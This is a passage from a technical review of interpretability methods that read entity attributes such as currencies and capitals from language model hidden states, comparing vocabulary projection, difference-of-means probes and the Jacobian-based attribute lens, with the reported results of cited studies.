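The model may also store an attribute in coordinates that the unembedding matrix doesn't use. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that only the last layers have to use the matrix's coordinates, while earlier layers can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. They cite earlier work in which the projection failed entirely on the BLOOM and OPT model families.

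Zahedi and colleagues found that the projection missed information the model was using. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's name, the state did not enter the projection's top five until layer 22 for American cities (median over prompts), and the country did not enter until layer 24 for cities elsewhere. The Jacobian lens, which allows for changes between layers, showed them from layers 7 and 15, respectively.

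To test whether the model used this information, they replaced the part of the hidden state that represented Texas with one for California. Swaps like this at layer 21 made the model name the new state's capital in 92% of pairs, and swapping countries at layer 18 worked in 98%. These swaps used directions from the Jacobian lens. With rows of the unembedding matrix instead, the success rates were only 38% for states and 25% for countries. Anyone relying on the plain projection at layer 18 would have concluded that the model had not yet identified the country.

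This is compatible with the argument that coordinates persist across layers. In the same study, adding a word's unembedding row to the state at the end of a prompt made the model output that word for at least 90% of items, from layers 6 to 8 onwards. So a direction that the output layer decodes as a word survives from early layers, but the model could store Texas in some other direction until it outputs the word.

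Projection can also miss information that a trained probe finds. Tuomi compared the state at "dog" in "hot dog" and "cold dog" in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even after subtraction, the best food word ranked only about 60th. A linear probe trained on other food and animal nouns classified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food with near certainty, and the one in "cold dog" as an animal. The probe needed labelled examples, but neither phrase was among them.

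Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *PatchLens* that an answer spanning several tokens, such as a longer name, yields a word fragment. Geva and colleagues accept such fragments, so "Wash" can count as "Washington". This is reasonable when the model's full answer is known, but a fragment alone may fit several attributes.

A miss can even come from the unembedding matrix rather than the hidden state. *Learning to Read Out* took the hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" from an early snapshot of Pythia-1B. The wrong verb, "is", scored higher than "are" with the unembedding matrix from the same snapshot, but "are" scored higher when the same hidden state was paired with the matrix from the end of training.

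### Why a hit can mislead

Some tokens rank highly whatever the entity is. In the middle layers of Phi-2, Tuomi found words like "not", "more" and "made" at the top for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that frequent tokens dominate early layers even through a fitted lens. Removing common words from the candidate set, as Geva and colleagues do, stops the most obvious of these tokens from counting as attributes, but some generic words remain. In their GPT-J examples, "Archives" appears for both Mark Messier, an ice hockey player, and the iPod Classic. If a Wikipedia paragraph about either mentions archives, the token counts as an attribute.

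Uninformative tokens can still indicate how much a model knows about an entity. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) fits weights to projected tokens to predict how accurately a model answers questions about an entity. The tokens that predicted poor accuracy were often numbers, abbreviations or suffixes. But this method adds a trained predictor to the projection, and it doesn't identify any particular fact the model knows.

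Words merely associated with an entity are harder to filter out. For Messier, the tokens after layer 35 of GPT-2 include three teams he played for ("Oilers", "Rangers" and "Canucks") and two he only played against ("Islanders" and "Leafs"). For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" appear alongside "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The attributes rate counts any word that occurs in the right paragraphs, so a rival team may well count as an attribute. Someone who picks "Indonesia" from the list as Sukarno's country has used the label, even though the projection did not use it.

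The length of a token's row matters too. In the invented example, tripling the row for "euro" to (−3, 3, 0) would raise its score from 0.8 to 2.4, enough to overtake "yen", although the row would still point in the same direction. To allow for this, Tuomi measures how closely a token's row aligns with the projected vector x, using the squared cosine of the angle between them. In a vocabulary of V tokens and a space of d dimensions, some row will align with a random vector by chance, up to about

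f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

For Phi-2 this threshold is 0.89%. At "dog" in "hot dog", the word "fried" topped the list after layer 5 with an alignment of only 0.6%, which is below it, so the top rank alone was weak evidence. The hit was right, though. When Tuomi replaced the early state at "dog" with the one from "cold dog", the model no longer continued the sentence with food.

A correct word can also be readable somewhere the model isn't using it. In the Dallas prompts, "Texas" appears at the last token as well as at the city's name. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped the state or country at the last token, the model gave the new capital in at most 8% of the American pairs and 22% of the others. When they swapped Texas for California in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento".

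### The case for the raw projection

Because the raw projection misses so much, many researchers now prefer lenses with fitted matrices, but Lincroft and colleagues chose the raw projection for PatchLens, a browser tool that lets non-experts inspect language models. The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens (trained to match a model's final output) must be fitted to each model, while the raw projection works on any model they can load, up to 405 billion parameters. They also argue that the projection is the model's own operation, whereas a fitted lens adds a step that the model never performs. They accept some loss of fidelity for these advantages.

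The second argument is only partly right. The model does use this matrix, but it never skips the remaining layers to apply it directly to a state from layer 20.

If the concern is that a readout might supply the answer, the raw projection is preferable to a fitted lens because it leaves out the model's later layers, so the link from Japan to the yen cannot come from them. If the projection returns "yen" at "Japan", the word must come either from what the model has computed so far or from a similarity between the vectors for the two words. Projecting the vector for "Japan" before any layer has processed it shows how much the similarity contributes.

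## Subtracting class averages

Vocabulary projection misses an attribute if the model stores it along a direction the unembedding matrix doesn't use. A researcher who knows the attribute for some entities can look for that direction by subtracting class averages, but this brings attribute labels back into the readout.

### From two averages to many

To find a direction for "in Africa", let μ₁ be the average hidden state of the African countries and μ₀ the average for all other countries. The difference-of-means direction is

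θ = μ₁ − μ₀

To classify a new country, the readout computes the dot product θ · h and answers "Africa" if the result is higher than it would be halfway between the two averages. This amounts to asking which average is closer, because

|h − μ₁|² < |h − μ₀|² exactly when θ · h > (|μ₁|² − |μ₀|²) / 2

With several continents, the researcher computes an average μ_k for each continent k and assigns a new country to the continent with the nearest average. The nearest average has the highest value of μ_k · h − |μ_k|²/2, so this readout has the same form as a trained linear probe, Wh + b, with the class averages as the rows of W. The two differ only in how the researcher obtains W and b.

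This method works better for continents than for currencies. Every inhabited continent has at least a dozen countries, so the researcher can hold some back for testing and still have enough to average. Only Japan uses the yen, so holding it back would leave no countries to average.

Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that gives a good theoretical reason to look at averages. The theorem, from work on erasing concepts from hidden states, shows that no linear readout can predict the class better than a constant guess if all classes have the same average. So any attribute that a linear probe can read must shift the averages.

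### Why a trained probe points elsewhere

The shift between averages is often not the best direction for telling the classes apart. For example, four invented countries might each have a hidden state made of two numbers. Being in Africa adds (1, 0) to the state, and being elsewhere subtracts (1, 0). A large population adds (2, 2), and a small one subtracts (2, 2).

| Invented country | Hidden state | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
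|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, large | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Africa, small | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Elsewhere, large | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Elsewhere, small | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference recovers the Africa direction exactly. Used as a readout, this direction misclassifies two of the four countries, because population also affects the score and pushes them to the wrong side of zero. Logistic regression finds a direction 45 degrees away, (1, −1), where population cancels out, and classifies all four correctly.

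Marks and Tegmark use an example of this kind to argue that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents a feature. The tilt can occur whenever some other feature varies in the data along a direction that is not perpendicular to the first, even if the two features are unrelated. Their alternative, mass-mean probing, keeps θ as the candidate for the model's own direction. When the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, it corrects the scoring rule:

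p = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the hidden states vary around their own class average. They leave out Σ⁻¹ for test examples from a different dataset. They prove that if both classes have a normal distribution with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same corrected direction. With the correction, mass-mean probing therefore uses a formula to compute roughly what a trained probe would learn.

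They compared the methods on LLaMA-2, a family of models from 2023, using true and false statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", so each label applies to an entity paired with an attribute, not to the entity alone. To test generalisation, they fitted each direction on one kind of statement and scored it on others. Mean differences did worse than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter model and about as well on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. With both methods, directions fitted only on number comparisons in the two larger models correctly labelled over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

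The methods differed more when Marks and Tegmark edited the hidden states. They gave the model a statement about a Spanish word and asked whether it was true or false. They added the direction to the states at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. An effect of 0 means that the model's answer did not change, and 1 means that it called the false statement true as confidently as it would a true one, or the reverse. The effects below are for directions fitted on the statements about cities.

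| Model | Edit | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | False to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | True to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | False to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | True to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

By their count, mean differences did better in seven of eight conditions, but most of that advantage comes from the 13-billion-parameter model. They also fitted a direction unrelated to truth, using ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It classified truth poorly, sometimes worse than chance. Yet in the 13-billion-parameter model, its mean difference scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the two edits, compared with 0.26 and 0.53 for a truth direction fitted on number comparisons. This may be because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely text. Whatever the reason, a direction can change the model's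 answer without representing the attribute the researcher had in mind.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested everything between the two extremes on three newer models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ θ

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the plain difference of means, and a small one gives nearly the full correction. The added term also solves a practical problem, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse.

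For truthfulness and sentiment, the readout worked best with λ close to the average variance per dimension. A random positive example then outscored a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the plain difference of means. But steering, which adds the direction to change the model's output, worked best with a direction closer to the plain difference. On truthfulness, the best readout direction moved the model's answers 21 to 64% as far as the plain difference did when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

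This supports Marks and Tegmark's distinction between reading a feature and locating it, but suggests that the uncorrected average is a weak readout. The correction is probably the better choice for finding only which continent a held-back country is in, although neither team tested entity attributes directly. At 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so the better readout also has many more values to estimate.

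### Agreement between two halves of the data

One clear advantage of plain averages is that they change less from sample to sample. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. They split the topics into two halves, estimated a sentiment direction from each half and measured the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

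For the model Gemma 4 E2B on English text, the cosine was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for the weights of logistic probes, although a probe at the same layer classified 98% of test messages correctly. Two probes can evidently both classify well while pointing in quite different directions. When they do, their weights partly reflect which examples the researcher collected. Mean differences were more stable than probe weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and token position or pooling that the team could compare, and in 17 of them the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. However, the team had chosen the layers for high agreement between mean differences, which favours that method.

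A stable direction can still measure the wrong thing. For Yoruba text in a model called AfroLlama, one layer gave a mean-difference agreement of 0.943, but its direction was almost identical (0.997) to one separating long sentences from short ones. Said and colleagues therefore excluded layers where the two directions overlapped too much. Continent averages could have a similar problem, because English text probably mentions European countries more often than African ones. Even a perfectly reproducible "Africa" direction might partly measure how familiar a country's name is. Comparing rarely mentioned European countries with often-mentioned African ones would help check this.

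### One step of gradient descent

The plain difference of means needs the same labels as a logistic probe and estimates as many weights, so it is training-free only in that it doesn't use gradient descent. Even this difference is small, because with balanced classes, a single full-batch gradient step from zero weights gives the logistic probe the same direction as the difference of means.

A logistic probe without an offset learns its weights w by minimising

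L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(w · hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(w · hᵢ))]

where yᵢ is 1 for an African country and 0 for any other. The gradient of this loss is

∇L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (σ(w · hᵢ) − yᵢ) hᵢ

If training starts from w = 0, the probe gives every country a probability of one half. Each African country then contributes −½hᵢ to the sum, and each other country +½hᵢ. With n/2 countries in each class, the gradient comes to −¼(μ₁ − μ₀). Gradient descent moves against the gradient by a step size η, so after one step

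w = (η/4)(μ₁ − μ₀)

which is the difference-of-means direction. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give the same derivation. It needs balanced classes, and most countries are outside Africa, but subtracting the overall average from every hidden state beforehand gives the same direction without the balance. With several continents, the first step of a softmax probe on these centred states likewise points each row of W towards that continent's average.

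So subtracting averages gives the same direction as a probe whose training stopped after one step. Im and Li note that later steps can move the probe well away from that direction, especially with few examples. How far it moves depends on the data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares fully trained logistic directions with mean differences in two models. For compassion, the average cosine was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen, so full training gave almost the same direction as subtraction. For honesty in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more, the average cosine was 0.80.

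The researcher also has to choose which text to run the model on. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed mean differences for 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat using seven types of prompt. The prompt types gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, but these steered the model about equally well. An Africa direction computed from one prompt is therefore one of several possible directions.

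### Memorising random labels

A single step sounds too little for a readout to memorise anything, but a short calculation shows otherwise. Take n random points in d dimensions, where every coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Give half of them the label +1 and half −1, at random. Half the difference of means is then

w = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ hⱼ

The readout gets training point i right if its score has the same sign as its label, that is, if yᵢ(w · hᵢ) is positive. Written out,

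yᵢ(w · hᵢ) = (1/n) [ |hᵢ|² + Σ_{j≠i} yᵢyⱼ(hⱼ · hᵢ) ]

The term |hᵢ|² is the point's own contribution. It appears because the point helped to form the average that now scores it, and it is always positive and close to d. The remaining n − 1 terms come from the other points. Each has a random sign and a typical size of √d, so together they add noise of about √(nd). The point's own contribution exceeds the noise by a factor of

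d / √(nd) = √(d/n)

With d = 4,096 and n = 100, this factor is 6.4. The readout gets a training label wrong only if the noise reaches 6.4 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which has a probability of less than one in ten billion. The readout therefore reproduces practically every random training label. New points contributed nothing to the averages, so their scores are only noise and accuracy on them stays at 50%.

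More classes make memorising easier. With m entities in each class, a point's own class exceeds any one other class by a factor of about √(d/2m), or 8.3 for continents with 30 countries each. The same reasoning has long applied to memory networks that store patterns by adding them together. For these, *Content Addressable Memory Without Catastrophic Forgetting by Heteroassociation with a Fixed Scaffold* (2022) derives noise of about √(patterns/units) relative to the stored signal.

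A readout can therefore learn the task without optimisation, so a difference of means needs the same test on held-out countries as a trained probe.

Real hidden states are far less even than these random points, because a few directions can carry most of the variance. If λ_k is the variance along the k-th principal direction, a point's own contribution is about Σλ_k and the noise is about √(n Σλ_k²). The factor becomes √(PR/n), where

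PR = (Σλ_k)² / Σλ_k²

is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions that share the variance. It equals d if they all share it equally and 1 if a single direction carries everything. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured this ratio on Wikipedia text. Putting those values into the formula gives a rough estimate of how many random labels a plain difference of means would reproduce from 100 examples.

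| Hidden states | Dimensions | Participation ratio | Factor for n = 100 | Random training labels reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even random points | 4,096 | 4,096 | 6.4 | 100 |
| Pythia-70m, final layer | 512 | 113 | 1.1 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, final layer | 3,584 | 19 | 0.44 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, middle layer | 3,584 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 53 |

On real activations, then, the plain difference of means can memorise poorly. The states at country names may vary more evenly than those in running text, so a researcher should compute the ratio on the actual data. When variance is uneven, a direction with a huge variance can also mask the attribute in the score. This may partly explain why Sadeghi and Becker got such poor readouts from uncorrected averages. In Gemma, they found that the mean difference had a large component that helped with neither reading nor steering.

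Correcting for the covariance shrinks these dominant directions and lets the readout memorise its training examples again. With fewer examples than dimensions and λ close to zero, the corrected direction is perpendicular to all the variation within each class. Every training example in a class then gets the same score, so the readout separates the classes perfectly whatever the labels are. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports a similar problem with a regression probe fitted to 26 magnitudes in 4,096 dimensions. The probe fit perfectly at every layer, so the quality of fit could not be used to choose a layer.

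Shuffled labels are a useful control for edits as well as for accuracy. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that a class-mean direction for whether an answer is correct shifted the model's verdict by 2.39 logits per unit of push. Directions fitted to shuffled labels shifted it by only 0.0018, even though a readout may be able to reproduce such labels on its training examples.

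### Adding an offset to a word

Researchers had tried to recover attributes by subtracting vectors well before they worked with transformers. They used models such as word2vec, from 2013, which has one fixed vector per word, like fastText. To find Japan's currency, a researcher took a known pair such as Algeria and dinar, and computed

x = v(dinar) − v(Algeria) + v(Japan)

The answer was the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with x. If that word was "yen", this seemed to show that the same offset leads from any country to its currency. The average of such offsets over many pairs equals the average currency vector minus the average country vector, so it is also a difference of class means.

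Linzen (2016) asked in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* how much of the success came from the offset. On the standard test set of 14 relations, which included country to currency, the usual method got about 60% of the answers right. But it excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. Without that rule, the nearest word was the starting word ("Japan" in the example) 93% of the time and the example's attribute ("dinar") another 5%. The offset was usually too small to move the result away from the starting word.

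Linzen then removed the offset and returned the starting word's nearest neighbour. This was right for 70% of plurals, because "bananas" is close to "banana". Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45% of plurals right. Another baseline added the example's attribute without subtracting its entity, which for Japan would mean looking for a word close to both "Japan" and "dinar". It scored about 31% over all relations. It could find the yen without any consistent offset, by finding a word that resembles other currencies and often occurs near "Japan".

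Reversing the questions gave further evidence. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy for American cities and their states fell from 69% to 17%. Linzen puts this down to many cities sharing a state, which makes their offsets unlikely to match. Across relations, the changes in accuracy correlated with the changes for the nearest-neighbour baseline (a correlation of 0.72).

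The offset contributed something, since the full method beat the baselines on every relation. But the method mostly failed on currencies, which had the fewest shortcuts to the answer and were among its worst results. Later work supports the criticism. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the score into separate terms and finds that the offsets of different pairs are not similar enough for the arithmetic to work as intended. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, notes that accuracy falls as the related words become less similar.

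Linzen recommended that anyone using the method also report how well it does without the offset. Hernandez and colleagues included an averaged offset among the baselines when they tested their attribute lens on transformers.

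## Using the model's own derivative for one relation

An averaged offset moves every country's hidden state in the same direction, whereas a matrix can move Japan's hidden state towards one currency and Mexico's towards another, because its effect depends on the state it multiplies. Hernandez and colleagues took such a matrix from the model's derivative, which measures how the final hidden state responds to small changes in the state at the entity's name. They call the resulting map a linear relational embedding, a term from earlier work by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton, and they call its use as a readout the attribute lens.

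### From a slope to a readout

A derivative is the slope of a function at one point. If a function has the value 5 and the slope 3 at x = 2, its value at 2.1 should be about 5.3. This estimate is exact for a straight line, but for a curve it usually gets worse the farther you move from x = 2.

The function here, F, takes the hidden state s at the end of the entity's name and returns the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write the attribute. It covers all the layers in between, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. F has a slope for every pairing of an input number with an output number, and the table of these slopes is the Jacobian J. Near an entity with state s₀, it gives the first-order approximation

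F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

The right-hand side is a matrix times the state, plus a fixed offset. Since the slopes at a single entity may be unusual, Hernandez and colleagues average over n examples of the relation:

W = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ and b = (1/n) Σᵢ [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

For a new entity, the readout estimates the final hidden state as

LRE(s) = βWs + b

and the model's own output head turns this estimate into a score for every token. The constant β is there because the plain slopes turn out to be too shallow. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which rescales states inside the model, so the slopes capture the direction of a change better than its size. When they compared pairs of entities on four relations, the final state changed on average 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted.

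Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, show what β does to the answer. They also apply β to the slopes inside b, and the readout becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

The first term is the average final state of the examples, so only the second term depends on the new entity. If β is too small, the first term dominates and the readout gives most countries the same currency. Some invented scores for Japan illustrate this.

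| Currency | Average over the examples | Shift for Japan | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| euro | 5 | −1 | 4 | 2.75 |
| yen | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.375 |
| dollar | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

### Country to currency

To build a currency lens for GPT-J, a researcher picks eight countries and writes a prompt for each. Each prompt lists the other seven countries with their currencies, then names the eighth and stops just before its currency. For each prompt, the researcher computes the model's Jacobian with respect to the state at the eighth country's name after layer 3. Averaging over the prompts gives W and b. To test the lens on Japan, the researcher computes βWs + b, where s is Japan's state after layer 3 and β = 2.25, and checks whether the top token matches the first token of the model's own answer.

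The lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so that token can be "yen" even if none of the eight example countries uses the yen, whereas an ordinary probe could not output "yen" in that case.

Hernandez and colleagues call the share of matches faithfulness. For currencies, it averaged 0.58 over 24 random draws of the example countries. The test is small, because eight of the thirty countries serve as examples and GPT-J answered about 19 of the other 22 correctly. Faithfulness is calculated only on those correct answers, so 0.58 means about 11 matching countries.

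OLMo-3-7B, a newer model released in 2025, did no better. Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.40 on currencies after choosing the layer and β that worked best. In a separate test with β fixed at 3, the lens recovered the currency of one country in ten. Capitals are much easier, with a faithfulness of 0.88 in both models.

### Results on 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues found faithfulness above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. It was 98% for the comparative forms of adjectives ("large", "larger") but only 6% for company CEOs.

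The lens matched the model more often than four simpler readouts did in each of the four groups of relations (factual, commonsense, linguistic and bias). The simpler readouts were the raw vocabulary projection, an averaged offset, a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples, and the lens applied to the entity's token vector before any layer has processed it. Because the lens did worse on these unprocessed vectors, the comparison shows that it depends on something the early layers contribute, and that resemblance between words cannot explain its success.

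None of the methods exceeded 6% on company CEOs, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies when prompted. Rohweder and colleagues also got only 5% on OLMo-3-7B. The methods tend to do worst on relations whose answers are people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

A high score is easier to get, and means less, when a relation has few possible answers. A lens for the gender of a first name, for example, has only two. Even at β = 0, when a lens gives every entity the same answer, faithfulness averaged 0.17 over all relations.

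Matching only the first token can also inflate scores. In OLMo-3-7B, the model's answer for where a person studied began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a lens could score well without identifying any particular university. Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 1.00 on presidents' birth years and election years, then noticed that the first token was a bare space. After they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

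### Why eight examples are enough

Regression and the attribute lens used the same number of examples but got very different amounts of information from them. For regression, an example is one input state paired with one output state. Each output number depends on 4,096 unknown weights, and eight examples give only eight equations for them, so infinitely many matrices fit perfectly. The usual choice is the matrix with the smallest weights, and its predictions are weighted sums of the eight output states it was fitted to. If none of these is about the yen, the regression has little chance of returning "yen".

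A Jacobian also describes how the output would change if the input state were slightly different in any of 4,096 directions. The researcher doesn't need examples of those changes, because software can calculate the slopes from the model's weights. Eight examples therefore provide eight full matrices, or about 134 million numbers, compared with about 33,000 output numbers for the regression. These numbers are far from independent, but they come from a model whose weights already encode the currencies. Hernandez and colleagues found that for most relations the scores levelled off after about five examples.

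Regression can work when it has enough labels. The linear probes that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on hundreds of entities did well on held-out ones. When they repeated the test on facts from T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a knowledge base, the right token ranked first at the best layer for 53 to 55% of facts in three models, while always guessing the most common answer scored 14 to 18%. So the failure of the eight-example regression shows only that regression needs more data than a method that can use the model's weights.

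### Editing the entity

A lens can agree with the model without reflecting how the model computes its answer. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. Suppose o is the final hidden state for Japan and o′ the one for Mexico. The edit

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

should change Japan's state enough to make the model answer "peso". W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions, because small, noisy ones would otherwise swamp the result. For currencies, it keeps 88 of the 4,096.

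They call the success rate of such edits causality. It averaged 0.81 over all relations and 0.98 for currencies, well above the faithfulness of 0.58. Even for company CEOs, 31% of the edits worked. Directly inserting the final state for the new answer, or its row of the unembedding matrix, worked less well, so the original edit does more than write the answer into the state.

This is good evidence that the model uses the directions W picks out, but those directions need not represent currency. An edit that replaced the model's whole representation of Japan with that of Mexico would also produce "peso". Hernandez and colleagues describe the edited state as an approximation of the other entity's state, and their edits worked about as well as swapping in that state. They also report that the text stays fluent after an edit. To show that the edit is specific to currency, one would have to check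 that the model still gives Tokyo as the capital of the edited "Japan".

### Prompts that bait the model

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the lens can expose falsehoods that contradict a model's own knowledge by giving GPT-J prompts designed to produce wrong answers. One kind of prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", then began the sentence a third time. The other stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. Each kind had 11,891 prompts, all about facts that the model got right without the distraction. The researchers applied the lens at the last mention of the entity, here "England", and looked for the true attribute.

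| Prompt | Readout | True attribute ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | Model's output | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Falsehood repeated | Attribute lens | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Instruction to repeat | Model's output | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The lens recovered many true answers that were missing from the output, but it is unclear whether the model had retrieved "London" while it was writing "Oslo". The state at "England" identifies England regardless of the surrounding text, and the lens is built from prompts without distractions, so it estimates what the model would normally output about England. Hernandez and colleagues found elsewhere that the lens works about as well on states from prompts that contain only the entity's name. This makes the readout easier to use, but it also suggests that the lens's result depends mainly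 on which entity it is given, and much less on what the model is doing with that entity.

Simply removing the distraction and prompting the model again would have done better on this test. This recovers the true answer every time, because Hernandez and colleagues selected only facts that the model gets right without the distraction. The lens would be more useful where nobody knows how to prompt the model for an undistorted answer, but these prompts do not test that case.

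### The claim that no training takes place

The example pairs, the grid search and the tuned constant all count against the claim that the lens avoids training "entirely", though they differ in how much they could affect the result.

The labels in the prompts have the least direct effect. They indicate which relation is meant and make the model more likely to answer in the expected form. The calculation never compares an output with a label, so the labels do not shape W the way they shape a probe's weights. A prompt such as "The currency of France is the" could in principle replace them, though the model might then answer less reliably.

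In the grid search, Hernandez and colleagues kept the combination of layer and rank of W† whose edits worked best. The layer can matter a great deal. For the sport an athlete plays, faithfulness held up from layer 7 to layer 17 and then fell sharply. They suggest that after layer 17 the state no longer describes the athlete and is instead used to predict the next word. The decline disappeared when the attribute came directly after the name in the prompt.

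The paper sets β to the value that gives the best correlation between faithfulness and causality across relations. For GPT-J, this value is 2.25, which raises average faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59 and the correlation from 0.58 to 0.84, compared with β = 1. The paper presents the strong correlation as evidence that the lens captures how the model works, but the correlation is strong partly because β was chosen to maximise it.

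Scoring only the facts the model gets right uses the labels again. GPT-J answered 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples correctly, so the published faithfulness doesn't cover the other 5,044. Rohweder and colleagues instead compare the lens with whatever the model answers, right or wrong. But they choose the layer and β on the same entities they score, so their results are in-sample, as they acknowledge.

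This tuning probably makes the scores somewhat too high, but it cannot supply the link from Japan to the yen, because a layer, a rank and a scaling constant cannot store a list of currencies. That link must come from the hidden state or from the later layers that W summarises. For currencies, W summarises nearly all the layers, since the lens reads the state after layer 3 of 28.

The way W is built rules out answers stored separately for a held-out country. Suppose a neuron in a later layer switches on only for Japan and adds "yen" to the output. The neuron is off for the eight example countries, and a small change to their states would not switch it on, so its slope there is close to zero and it hardly affects W. A lens that works on a held-out country must therefore rely on computations that the countries share. It would lose answers that the model looks up entity by entity, which may be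 why it fails on CEOs.

### What the matrix and the offset contribute

Rohweder and colleagues tested whether the readout's matrix term or its offset carries the relation. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B names both correctly. With β = 3, the capital lens got 12 capitals right. When they replaced its matrix term, βWs, with the one from the largest-city lens and kept the capital lens's offset b, the mixed lens still returned 12 capitals. The opposite swap kept 8 of the 12 largest cities. A matrix term from a prompt about currency gave 6 capitals, and the offset alone gave none.

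So the offset appears to determine which kind of answer the lens returns, and the matrix mainly brings out which country the answer is about. If currencies work the same way, the lens finds "yen" by combining "a currency" with "something Japanese". This would resemble the word-vector shortcut Linzen described, which looks for a word close to both "Japan" and "dinar". Consistent with this account, the city lenses sometimes mistakenly returned a famous city associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco or Geneva for Switzerland.

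In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) had similarly concluded that a map extracts a coarse property, such as country or gender, and does not represent a specific relation. They applied each relation's map to the entities of every other relation. On an extended set of 79 relations, maps often worked well on relations they were not made for. The maps for the gender associated with a character trait, an occupation and a university degree were interchangeable, with scores around 0.65, and the occupation map even beat the character-trait map on character traits. Maps for different relations whose answer is a country also worked on one another's entities.

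Some of the overlap probably comes from shared tokens. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, for example, and many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. Christ and colleagues also report that they obtained their maps from a parameterised function, not directly from the Jacobian, and they scored the maps against the true answers. Their results may therefore not apply in detail to the attribute lens, but the swaps on OLMo-3-7B show a similar overlap in maps made from derivatives.

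How much the Jacobian and the offset each contribute depends on the relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) dropped the offset and tested the Jacobian alone on GPT-J, using sets of fifty word pairs.

| Relations | Jacobian alone (%) | Jacobian with offset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms, such as plurals (14 relations) | 90 | 95 |
| All other relations | 40 | 61 |

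For word forms, the Jacobian accounts for nearly all of the lens's accuracy. For the colours of things, tested in several languages on Llama-7b, the full lens scored 70%, the Jacobian alone scored 19%, and adding only the offset to the entity's state scored 45%. The offset is the same for every entity, so much of that 45% may come from favouring common colours. Xia and Kalita did not test edits, so their results measure only agreement with the model's output.

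### Predicting which relations work

If the matrix mainly brings out what is distinctive about an entity, we should be able to predict where the lens will work without mentioning any relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with an "entity lens". They took derivatives at entities of the same type under the prompt "... is known for", used no attribute labels, and recorded how highly this lens ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. Over 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own lens, compared with 0.46 for counts of how often the entity and the answer appear together in the model's training documents.

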